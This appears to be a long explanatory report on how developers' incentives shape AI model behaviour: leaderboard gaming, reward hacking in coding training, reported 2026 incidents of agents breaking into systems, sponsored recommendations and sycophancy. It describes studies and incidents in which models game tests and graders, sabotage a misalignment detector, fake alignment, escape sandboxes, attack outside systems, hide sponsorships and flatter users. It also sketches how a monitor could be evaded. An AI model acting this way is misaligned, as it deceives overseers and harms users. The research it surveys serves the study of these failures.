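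Developers can now gain publicity by making their models guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's high place on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, advertised Argon's successor as the model least likely to hallucinate. We would expect this from the guessing argument if developers respond to scoring, but Google may have reduced guessing for other reasons, such as complaints from business customers.

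### The special version of Llama 4 Maverick

Factual tests at least have right answers, but a model's score in a public-vote ranking depends entirely on what voters like. A developer can therefore raise the score by making the model's answers more pleasant to read.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score that put it in second place on LMArena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released for download. Readers found the experimental version's replies long, chatty and full of emojis.

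LMArena responded on X that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the replies themselves, and said it would change its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed about 32nd. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training Llama 4 on test questions.

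The gap between second and 32nd place shows how far a developer can climb by optimising for voters. But the people who downloaded Maverick got the lower-ranked version, so the leaderboard seems to have shaped the model Meta built for it more than the one Meta released. The case is strong evidence that Meta was aiming for a high ranking, but weaker evidence that this aim changed the model most people used.

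### Private testing before a release

A few weeks later, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Chatbot Arena covering 243 models from 42 developers and about two million votes. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions under false names and then publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Including the separate image leaderboard, Meta had 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

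Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It nevertheless planned to mark some scores as provisional. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the label would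 stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the same paper they gave a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

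Most of the difference comes from how much each side assumed the versions' scores would vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. LMArena's gain of 11 points from 50 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which luck alone could plausibly produce. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65, so the versions would have to differ in ways that voters notice.

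Luck inflates a model's ranking but doesn't change how the model talks. Real differences between versions matter more for behaviour, and private testing lets a developer find the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it believes any large gain must come from a better model, but that is true only if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

To test the effect of training on the Arena's data, Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models with the same training budget but different shares of Arena examples. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show how people would vote. The experiment still shows that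 a model can become much better at one kind of test without becoming much better in general. Large developers have the most Arena data to train on, as Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

### Length, formatting and tone

LMArena's own researchers have tried to measure how much voters reward style. In an analysis from August 2024, they added four features of the replies to the statistical model behind the ranking: length, headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the model becomes

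log-odds that A beats B = (skill of A − skill of B) + γ × (difference in style)

where γ measures how strongly voters favour the style. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. If A's longer replies account for 0.30 of that, its lead in skill is only 0.11, and it would win about 53% of votes if both models wrote in the same style.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted replies, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, after the trouble with Llama 4, LMArena extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, and found that voters tended to favour more positive replies. It had already said that style and tone seemed to be an important factor in Maverick's success.

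These are correlations, so adjusting for style may also remove some real quality. A longer reply sometimes wins because it contains more useful information. A cheerful tone is different from sycophancy, although the Meta researchers who studied agreement in the Arena's votes found signs that voters favour sycophancy too.

LMArena later made the style-adjusted ranking its default, which reduces how much developers can raise their rank through length and formatting. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis also had a test of how models communicate, which grades 30 personality traits separately from whether the answers are correct. But LMArena's adjustment does not change the votes, and developers can still train on those.

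## Coding models rewarded for passing tests

Public tests that reward guessing affect a model only if its developer trains or selects for high scores on them. In programming, passing tests is often the training goal itself. Companies that sell coding agents, which are models that write and run code with little supervision, need them to produce working software. Passing automatic checks is the easiest sign of working software to count, so developers reward models for it, although a model can sometimes pass the checks without doing the task.

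### Why an imperfect check rewards a shortcut

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for an article published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They explain that a training task consists of a prompt and a grader, and the model attempts it inside an environment, such as a copy of a software project. The prompt might be a request to fix a bug, which the grader checks by running the project's tests. The model makes many attempts at each task and learns nothing if they all pass or all fail, so developers look for tasks that are hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

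The grader checks only what its designers thought to check. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, describes coding agents that learn to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Similarly, a customer service agent rewarded for marking complaints as resolved can learn to close them without solving the customer's problem.

Hard tasks make this worse. In an example with invented numbers, an honest attempt passes 5% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. If the model tries the shortcut in only 1% of its attempts, shortcuts make up this share of the attempts that pass:

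(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Training on passing attempts that include shortcuts makes shortcuts more common, so they make up an even larger share of the passes in the next round. If the task is impossible, every attempt that passes uses a shortcut.

### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks changes in other ways. Mowshowitz quotes their account at length in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

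The researchers told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its commercial models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. When it did, its scores for several other kinds of misbehaviour also rose, although nothing in the training rewarded those behaviours. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

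Telling the model about the shortcuts in advance makes the experiment less like ordinary training, where a model has to find them. But people discuss such shortcuts online, so a model could easily learn about them in pretraining.

RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. This could make things worse, because a developer that tested mainly in chat would think it had solved the problem. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help. Making the shortcuts impossible helped, as did more varied safety training. Mowshowitz also reports that when cheating worked only half the time, the wider effect was roughly half as large, so a few faulty tasks would not necessarily ruin a model.

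One remedy was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, this reduced the wider misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

### Why permission changes what a model learns

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had described this method a month earlier and called it inoculation prompting. In four fine-tuning experiments, they added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The models learned less of that behaviour while still learning the intended skill nearly as well.

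The likely explanation is that training strengthens whatever tendencies made the rewarded reply probable, and those tendencies depend on the instructions. A model that knows its developers want a real solution disobeys them by cheating, so a tendency to disobey makes cheating more likely. If the instructions allow the shortcut, an obedient model will take it too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model can act as either of two programmers, a cooperative one (95% likely) or one who ignores people's wishes (5%). Without permission, the first cheats 2% of the time and the second 60%. If we see the model cheat, the probability that it is acting as the second programmer is

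(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61%

Suppose that, with permission, the cooperative programmer takes the shortcut 90% of the time and the other takes it 95% of the time. The same calculation gives about 5%, so cheating is almost no evidence of which programmer it is. Training does not perform this calculation, but rewarding the cheating in the first case would favour the second programmer much more.

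This explanation requires the model to recognise that cheating is unwanted. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) offers some evidence that models do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, monitored models' written reasoning during its tests and concluded that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

Giving a model permission to cheat is only a partial remedy. The model in Anthropic's experiment still cheated, so a developer that wants working code also has to repair the tasks. Mowshowitz reprints an exchange between Oliver Habryka and an OpenAI employee, in which Habryka objected that when a task is crucial, nobody can tell the model that cheating is fine.

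### Attempts to reproduce the result

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained openly available models on programming tasks that they had made vulnerable to three shortcuts. When the prompt described the shortcuts and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most training runs.

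Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table shows the runs in which models learned about the shortcuts only from invented documents and then began to cheat. The average covers six tests, one of which measures whether the model will frame a colleague.

| Model and run | Average misbehaviour | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
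| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the effect comes from that one test. The other five average only about 2.4% in the first run. Two open models from OpenAI did not learn to cheat from the documents, and in another version of the experiment the larger one behaved better after training than before. For some models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. The replication confirms that models readily learn to exploit faulty checks, but suggests that how much other misbehaviour follows depends on the model and its earlier training.

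In a larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own tasks that they knew to be vulnerable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers to a test. It never made such attacks before this training. But the trained model behaved well when there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or wanted to preserve itself. It seems to have learned to pursue high scores, a narrower disposition than the general malice the 2025 study described.

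Comparing the model before and after this training doesn't show how much of the change came from the faulty tasks and how much from additional reinforcement learning of any kind. Training another copy for as long on sound tasks would separate the two effects. Also, all 80 tasks were known to be faulty, whereas a normal training run mixes faulty tasks with many sound ones.

The model's cheating would have been hard to catch, because its overall result on an automated alignment test improved slightly after it learned to cheat (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*). Mowshowitz also reports that making a task impossible raised the model's rate of cheating from 37% to 97%.

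### From cheating on tests to attacking real systems

Real incidents in 2026 made these experiments seem less artificial. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were being scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

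Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic suggested that faulty training tasks were at least partly responsible. Its later, more thorough assessment was less clear about the cause. Anthropic identified recklessness in pursuit of a task and a tendency to explain away evidence that the models were on the real internet. It found no single cause for the second fault, which appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks were probably not rewarding it directly. Faulty tasks could still be a cause of the recklessness.

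Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the problem could become catastrophic. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He expects better graders and repaired tasks to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

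Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's 2025 study, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he acknowledges that earlier models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had worrying habits, and says one Claude model "loves hacking test cases", but he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Barber and Denain's interviews also suggest that models had become better at not cheating over the previous year. Leike wrote in January, and the summer's incidents have since given him reason to reconsider. But he never claimed that progress would be automatic. "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

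In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue against treating the incidents mainly as an alignment crisis. They propose a position between those of AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic's assessment lends some support to the cybersecurity view, because the company believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. However, isolation can prevent an attack without changing the model's disposition, and Christiano is concerned about models that people can no longer contain.

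### Whether faulty checks are the company's fault

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents distracts from managers' decisions. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk helping the company defend itself. For training tasks, this argument depends on whether deadlines, purchasing decisions or competition made the checks worse.

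Anthropic's August report provides the best evidence. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faulty ones were accumulating faster than staff could remove or repair them. In February, it had discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards, partly by adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer.

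Anthropic's 10% figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as environments where cheating worked, so the share that rewarded cheating was probably smaller than Mowshowitz assumes. The report still directly links the pace of work to the quality of the checks, but it does not explain why the company chose that pace. Competition with OpenAI and Google is a plausible reason, but that is an inference. No public document shows a manager skipping a check to meet a deadline.

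The evidence about purchased tasks is weaker. @SkyeSharkie, who had been laid off by a company that sells training data, wrote on X that the company rushed nearly all its environments and expected staff to work around faults, strongly discouraging them from reporting any because reports reduced output. This is one person's unverified account of an unnamed supplier, and it concerns tasks in which models operate ordinary software, not programming tests. The same person later gave Mowshowitz a second-hand report that Anthropic had paused purchases because the products were so poor. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe a similar pressure in milder terms, and one founder said that maintaining quality while expanding was the number one bottleneck.

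Cheap checks may lose a developer money, though. Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on it. Saving a few hundred dollars on a bad task could therefore waste far more on computing. This gives a company a strong reason to remove tasks that don't work at all, which show up as scores that stay at zero. A task with an exploitable check is easier to miss, because the scores rise and training appears to be succeeding.

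Any developer would have some of this problem, whatever its motives. Qi and colleagues write that the industry has no general solution, and they expect cheating to become harder to prevent as models improve. The AI Security Institute doesn't sell a coding agent, and its models cheated too. However, its researchers deliberately built weaknesses into the checks, so their experiment shows that models will exploit such weaknesses, but not that a careful developer would leave as many in place.

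Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic greatly underinvested in their checks, but also that no amount of work will remove every fault. A reader who commented on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that developers don't need to remove every fault if they usually catch and punish cheating. In the invented example above, honest work passes 5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. If a monitor catches a fraction d of shortcuts and the company subtracts a penalty P for each, the average reward for the shortcut is

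0.90 × (1 − d) − d × P

If the only penalty for a caught shortcut is a score of zero, the monitor has to catch more than about 94% of shortcuts before honest work earns a higher score on average. A one-point penalty lowers that threshold to about 45%. The calculation assumes that the monitor never punishes honest work and that the model can't learn which shortcuts the monitor misses. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because punishing only the shortcuts that the monitor catches also rewards the model for evading it. Anthropic says it adapted its new monitor for training in a way meant to avoid creating that incentive.

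## Advertising, subscriptions and the wish to look reliable

Companies care about usage, ratings and passed tests largely because these bring in money. A company that sells subscriptions depends on its users, while one that sells adverts also depends on advertisers, who may want users to hear something other than the best answer. OpenAI now sells both, so ChatGPT is a natural first case for examining whether a developer's source of income affects what its models say.

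### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Altman had called them a "last resort" about two years earlier (Tangermann, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). The test covered adults in the United States on the free version or on Go, a cheap subscription. People on more expensive plans saw no adverts. Free users could turn adverts off by accepting fewer messages a day (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisers would not see conversations.

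Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned the same day. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She did not object to adverts in themselves, since models are expensive to run. But people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called an "archive of human candor that has no precedent". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she thought using that archive for advertising carried a serious risk of manipulation, and she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises. The rules OpenAI announced in February do not resolve her objection, because it concerns what the company may do later.

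The business has grown quickly. By the end of August, adverts were earning $1 billion a year at an annualised rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far, up from 20,000 in late August according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI still says adverts don't influence answers. It also says it screens conversations to help keep adverts away from emotionally vulnerable users, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. A custom language model works out what the user wants, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning advert, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

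OpenAI forbids advertisers from shaping answers, but advertising could still affect ChatGPT indirectly. OpenAI can show more adverts when people send more messages, which gives it another reason to launch whichever version people use most, as it did in April 2025. It is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advert can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent, and the business presumably wants the agent to sell its products.

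### Models told to favour a sponsor

Several experiments have tested what happens when a company asks a model to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

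In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored flight and disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, the user was in financial trouble, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of a flight it brought up | Suggested a payday lender |
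|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Every model received the same system prompt, which set the commercial goal, so the differences between them must come from the models. No developer did best on everything. Claude almost never suggested a payday lender, but it also almost never disclosed a sponsorship. When the prompt encouraged models to promote study services and the user asked for help with a maths problem, Claude solved the problem but also mentioned a sponsor 25% of the time, while GPT-5.1 never mentioned one.

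Wu and colleagues also varied the site's commission from 1% to 20%. Most models responded to how much the price would matter to the user, but less consistently to the commission, which suggests that they were following an instruction more than pursuing the company's profit. A different prompt could steer most models towards the customer's interests, but the rate at which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90% even when the prompt told them to consider only those interests.

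*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1.0% and zero. One short request from the user can therefore outweigh whatever inclination these models have to help a sponsor.

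Users will make that request only if they suspect something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot promoted those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% under ordinary search placement, which is close to chance. Most people did not notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect. The chatbot needed only an instruction to persuade people, whereas the models in El and Zou's simulated sales contests learned to persuade from rewards.

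These experiments show what a company could get models from early 2026 to do by instructing them. OpenAI says it does not give ChatGPT such instructions, so the experiments are better evidence about shopping assistants, and perhaps about Sponsored Agents, than about ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

### Favouring the developer without instructions

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies, without a system prompt, on 660 messages written to provoke manipulative replies. Other language models graded the replies. A reply counted as "brand bias" if it made the developer or its products look better than competitors, and as "user retention" if it tried to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.

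| Developer (models tested) | Brand bias | User retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4) | 31–64% | 65–95% |
| Google (3) | 25–41% | 78–91% |
| Meta (1) | 26% | 97% |
| Anthropic (4) | 10–22% | 41–84% |
| Mistral (2) | 1–8% | 65–93% |

The messages were meant to provoke these replies, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users would see them. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but they examined only replies, not how any company trained its models. The retention scores are especially hard to attribute to a business goal. Mistral 7B scored 93%, although people can download it and run it themselves, in which case Mistral earns nothing when they keep chatting.

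A model may also favour a company because its prompt identifies it as that company's product. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling GPT-4o and a Gemini model that they were either ChatGPT or Gemini, regardless of which they really were. The models then rated job candidates or software associated with one or the other. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option matching their assigned identity. If brand bias depends on the name in the prompt, a developer could create it without rewarding loyalty in training.

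The models in DarkBench are now old, and later results are mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. Effects this small, in opposite directions, don't suggest a common commercial cause. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tests a case closer to a company's interests. It compares how models answer questions about news stories that embarrass their own developer and stories that embarrass others, and finds that some models play down their own developer's controversies.

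### Two theories of adverts and subscriptions

Economists have also worked out what a profit-seeking developer would do under various assumptions. In Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' (2026) *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, a company decides whether to include an advert in each reply to a non-paying user. An advert earns money immediately if the user reads the reply, but leaving it out makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The theory assumes that adverts drive people away and, in its basic version, that subscribers never leave.

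The company does best by showing an advert only when the immediate revenue exceeds the future revenue it would lose. If an advert would earn 2 cents but an advert-free reply would add 3 cents to expected future revenue, the company should leave the advert out. Competition makes adverts less attractive to the company, because annoyed users can go elsewhere. In the researchers' simulations, companies that showed many adverts earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and removing the adverts later did not fully undo the damage.

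*Monetizing Intelligence* assumes a monopoly instead. The company offers several plans that differ in quality, price and amount of advertising, and some users value quality more than others. Adverts make a plan less useful, for instance by slanting a recommendation or making people reluctant to share information. But better answers make adverts more valuable, perhaps because the company can match the adverts more closely to the user's needs.

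Ji and colleagues find that advertising can pay for useful service for people who would otherwise get none. It can also hurt subscribers who never see an advert, because when the company makes its middle plans worse, people on the best plan have less reason to downgrade and the company can charge them more for the same service. A moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than no limit, and better than a ban, which removes the money that pays for the cheaper plans.

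The two theories differ on how well a developer's wish for subscribers protects users, partly because only in the first can users switch to a rival. Both assume that adverts reduce the value of the service, and neither includes a test of whether a real developer behaves as described.

### A company that wants its model to look reliable

A developer wants people to think its models are reliable, however it earns its money. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this wish can make sycophancy profitable even if nobody rewards agreement. In the paper's theory, a company advertises how well its model does on some tasks, such as graduate mathematics. A user then asks about something else, where the model may be less reliable, and uses the answer to judge whether the model is as good as advertised.

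The theory treats the answer as a number:

- μ₀ is the answer the user expects, which the model knows.
- s is the answer the model's evidence points to, which may be wrong.
- β is how much weight the evidence deserves, from 0 to 1. The honest estimate is μ₀ + β(s − μ₀).
- β_H is this weight for a model as reliable as advertised, and β_L is the lower weight for the weaker model the user may actually have.
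- t is how far the weaker model's honest estimate is from μ₀, and r(t) is how far its stated answer is from μ₀.

An answer is sycophantic if r(t) is closer to zero than t is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. The company chooses the rule r in advance, as it might in training, and the user knows the rule. The company wants her to believe she has the reliable model, so it chooses r to maximise the average logarithm of the odds she gives to that possibility.

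At first, the theory predicts that the company will push its model's answers away from what the user already believes. A reliable model relies more on its evidence, so its answers are often far from what she expected. A weaker model's honest answers stay closer to her expectations, so she can tell that it is weaker. The company can hide this by multiplying every t by a factor k greater than 1. If the user never checks answers, the best k is √(β_H/β_L), which makes the weaker model's answers vary exactly as much as the reliable one's.

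Checking makes exaggeration costly, because exaggerated answers tend to be farther from the truth. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, a, the best factor solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H)·k = [a·β_L/(1 − β_H)]·(k − 1)

The left side is the benefit of exaggerating slightly more, and the right side is the added loss when she checks. At k = 1, which is honesty, the added loss is zero and the benefit is positive, so some exaggeration is always better than none, even if she checks everything.

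Suppose a user expects loft insulation to cut her heating bill by 10%, and the model's evidence points to 20%. With β_L = 0.3, the honest estimate is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13%. With β_H = 0.97, the company's best rule gives these answers:

| Share of answers the user checks | k | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 15.4% |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 13.6% |
| All | 1.06 | 13.2% |

People may not check all answers equally, though. They may accept an answer that fits their expectations and look up one that surprises them. A check hurts the weaker model even when it is honest, because its estimates are less accurate. On average, checking an honest answer lowers the log-odds that the user has the reliable model by

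D₀ = ½ · (R − 1 − ln R), where R = (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H)

In the example, R is about 23.3 and D₀ is about 9.6, a drop that would turn even odds into roughly 1 in 15,000. The company therefore has a strong reason to avoid checks, which it can do by keeping answers close to what the user expects.

Cheng and Reshidi calculated the best rule for a user who never checks an answer that exactly matches her expectation, but checks up to a quarter of surprising ones. With the same values of β, the model is sycophantic when its honest estimate is within about 1.4 standard deviations of her expectation, which is about 85% of the time, and exaggerates when the estimate is further away. If the standard deviation of the user's belief about her heating bill is 5 percentage points, and her checking is scaled to match, the model's answer would fall between 10% and its honest estimate of 13%.

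They also prove that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check its answers. Some sycophancy is optimal once users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, and it spreads as the advertised reliability approaches perfection. Sycophancy fades when the model is nearly as reliable as advertised. It also fades when the model has almost no information about the topic, because the model would then have to exaggerate to resemble the reliable one.

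The theory doesn't depend on users enjoying agreement, although experiments show that they often do. If it is right, a developer could remove every reward for pleasing users and still have a reason to train a sycophantic model.

However, the theory makes strong assumptions. Real users don't know a company's rule for distorting answers, and looking something up rarely reveals the exact truth. There is also no evidence that any developer has made this calculation. But ordinary feedback could have a similar effect even if no developer intends it. If users click thumbs-down only on errors they discover, and check only surprising answers, training on those clicks will penalise surprising errors more than agreeable ones. Kerr's insurance clerks learned to overpay for much the same reason.

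The theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found that models accept a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits the prediction, but models might defer more in law simply because they are less certain of the answers.

### Whether subscriptions serve users better

The argument for subscriptions is that a dissatisfied subscriber can cancel, and no advertiser is paying for a different answer. The sponsorship experiments support part of this argument, since they show that a seller's interests can conflict with a user's and that many models will help the seller.

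A company that charges by the month also gains when users become attached to its product. Kran and colleagues based DarkBench's categories mainly on the incentives of such businesses. A user who likes flattery may keep paying for it. OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025, more than nine months before it showed its first advert, so a developer can reward return visits without advertising revenue.

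The models' results on these tests don't closely match how their developers earn money. Google earns most of its money from advertising, yet Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight less often than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's models showed the most brand bias in DarkBench, even though the company did not yet sell adverts. Anthropic has stayed free of adverts, and its models did well on several of these tests, which fits the argument for subscriptions. But the companies also differ in many other ways, including how they train their models.

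Selling to businesses creates another conflict, because the customer who pays is often not the person in the conversation. The booking site in Wu and colleagues' experiment is this kind of customer. A developer that depends on such firms has a reason to make its models follow their instructions, even at users' expense. It can also use training to limit how far the models do so. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared a Llama model before and after alignment training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendations when the business context called for it. Training also changed whose interests the model put first. Park sees this as a problem for businesses, but such limits could also protect a user from a business that wants to steer them towards a payday lender.

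Researchers have measured how models respond to sponsors' instructions and how people respond to those models. But none of these studies compares one developer's models before and after its source of income changed, so the idea that advertising or subscription income changes how a developer trains its models is still a theory. OpenAI could start by giving ChatGPT models from before and after February 2026 the same tests for sycophancy and brand bias, with no system prompt. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so OpenAI would also need to disclose whether it now considers advertising revenue when deciding which version to launch.

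## Who inside a developer can stop a model from shipping

However a developer makes its money, someone inside it decides whether to launch each model. OpenAI could have avoided its flattering April 2025 update by giving its testers' doubts more weight than the A/B test results. It would not have needed to learn to train a better model, because it could have kept the older version already in use. This suggests a developer could get better-behaved models by changing who approves a launch, what they measure and whether they can refuse.

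### The case for a veto

A developer can send a faulty model back for more training. Some employees will notice faults that don't show up in usage figures. If they can block a launch, fewer faulty models reach the public, and engineers have a reason to change the training that produced the fault. Over many releases, this should select against the flattery that can result from always launching the model people return to most.

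The argument fails if reviewers miss the fault, managers overrule them, or engineers fix the fault only in the situations reviewers test.

An example with invented numbers shows why managers might overrule good reviewers. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a serious behavioural fault. Testers object to 60% of the faulty models and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones. Without a veto, 10% of launches are faulty. With one, the share is

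(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 4.7%

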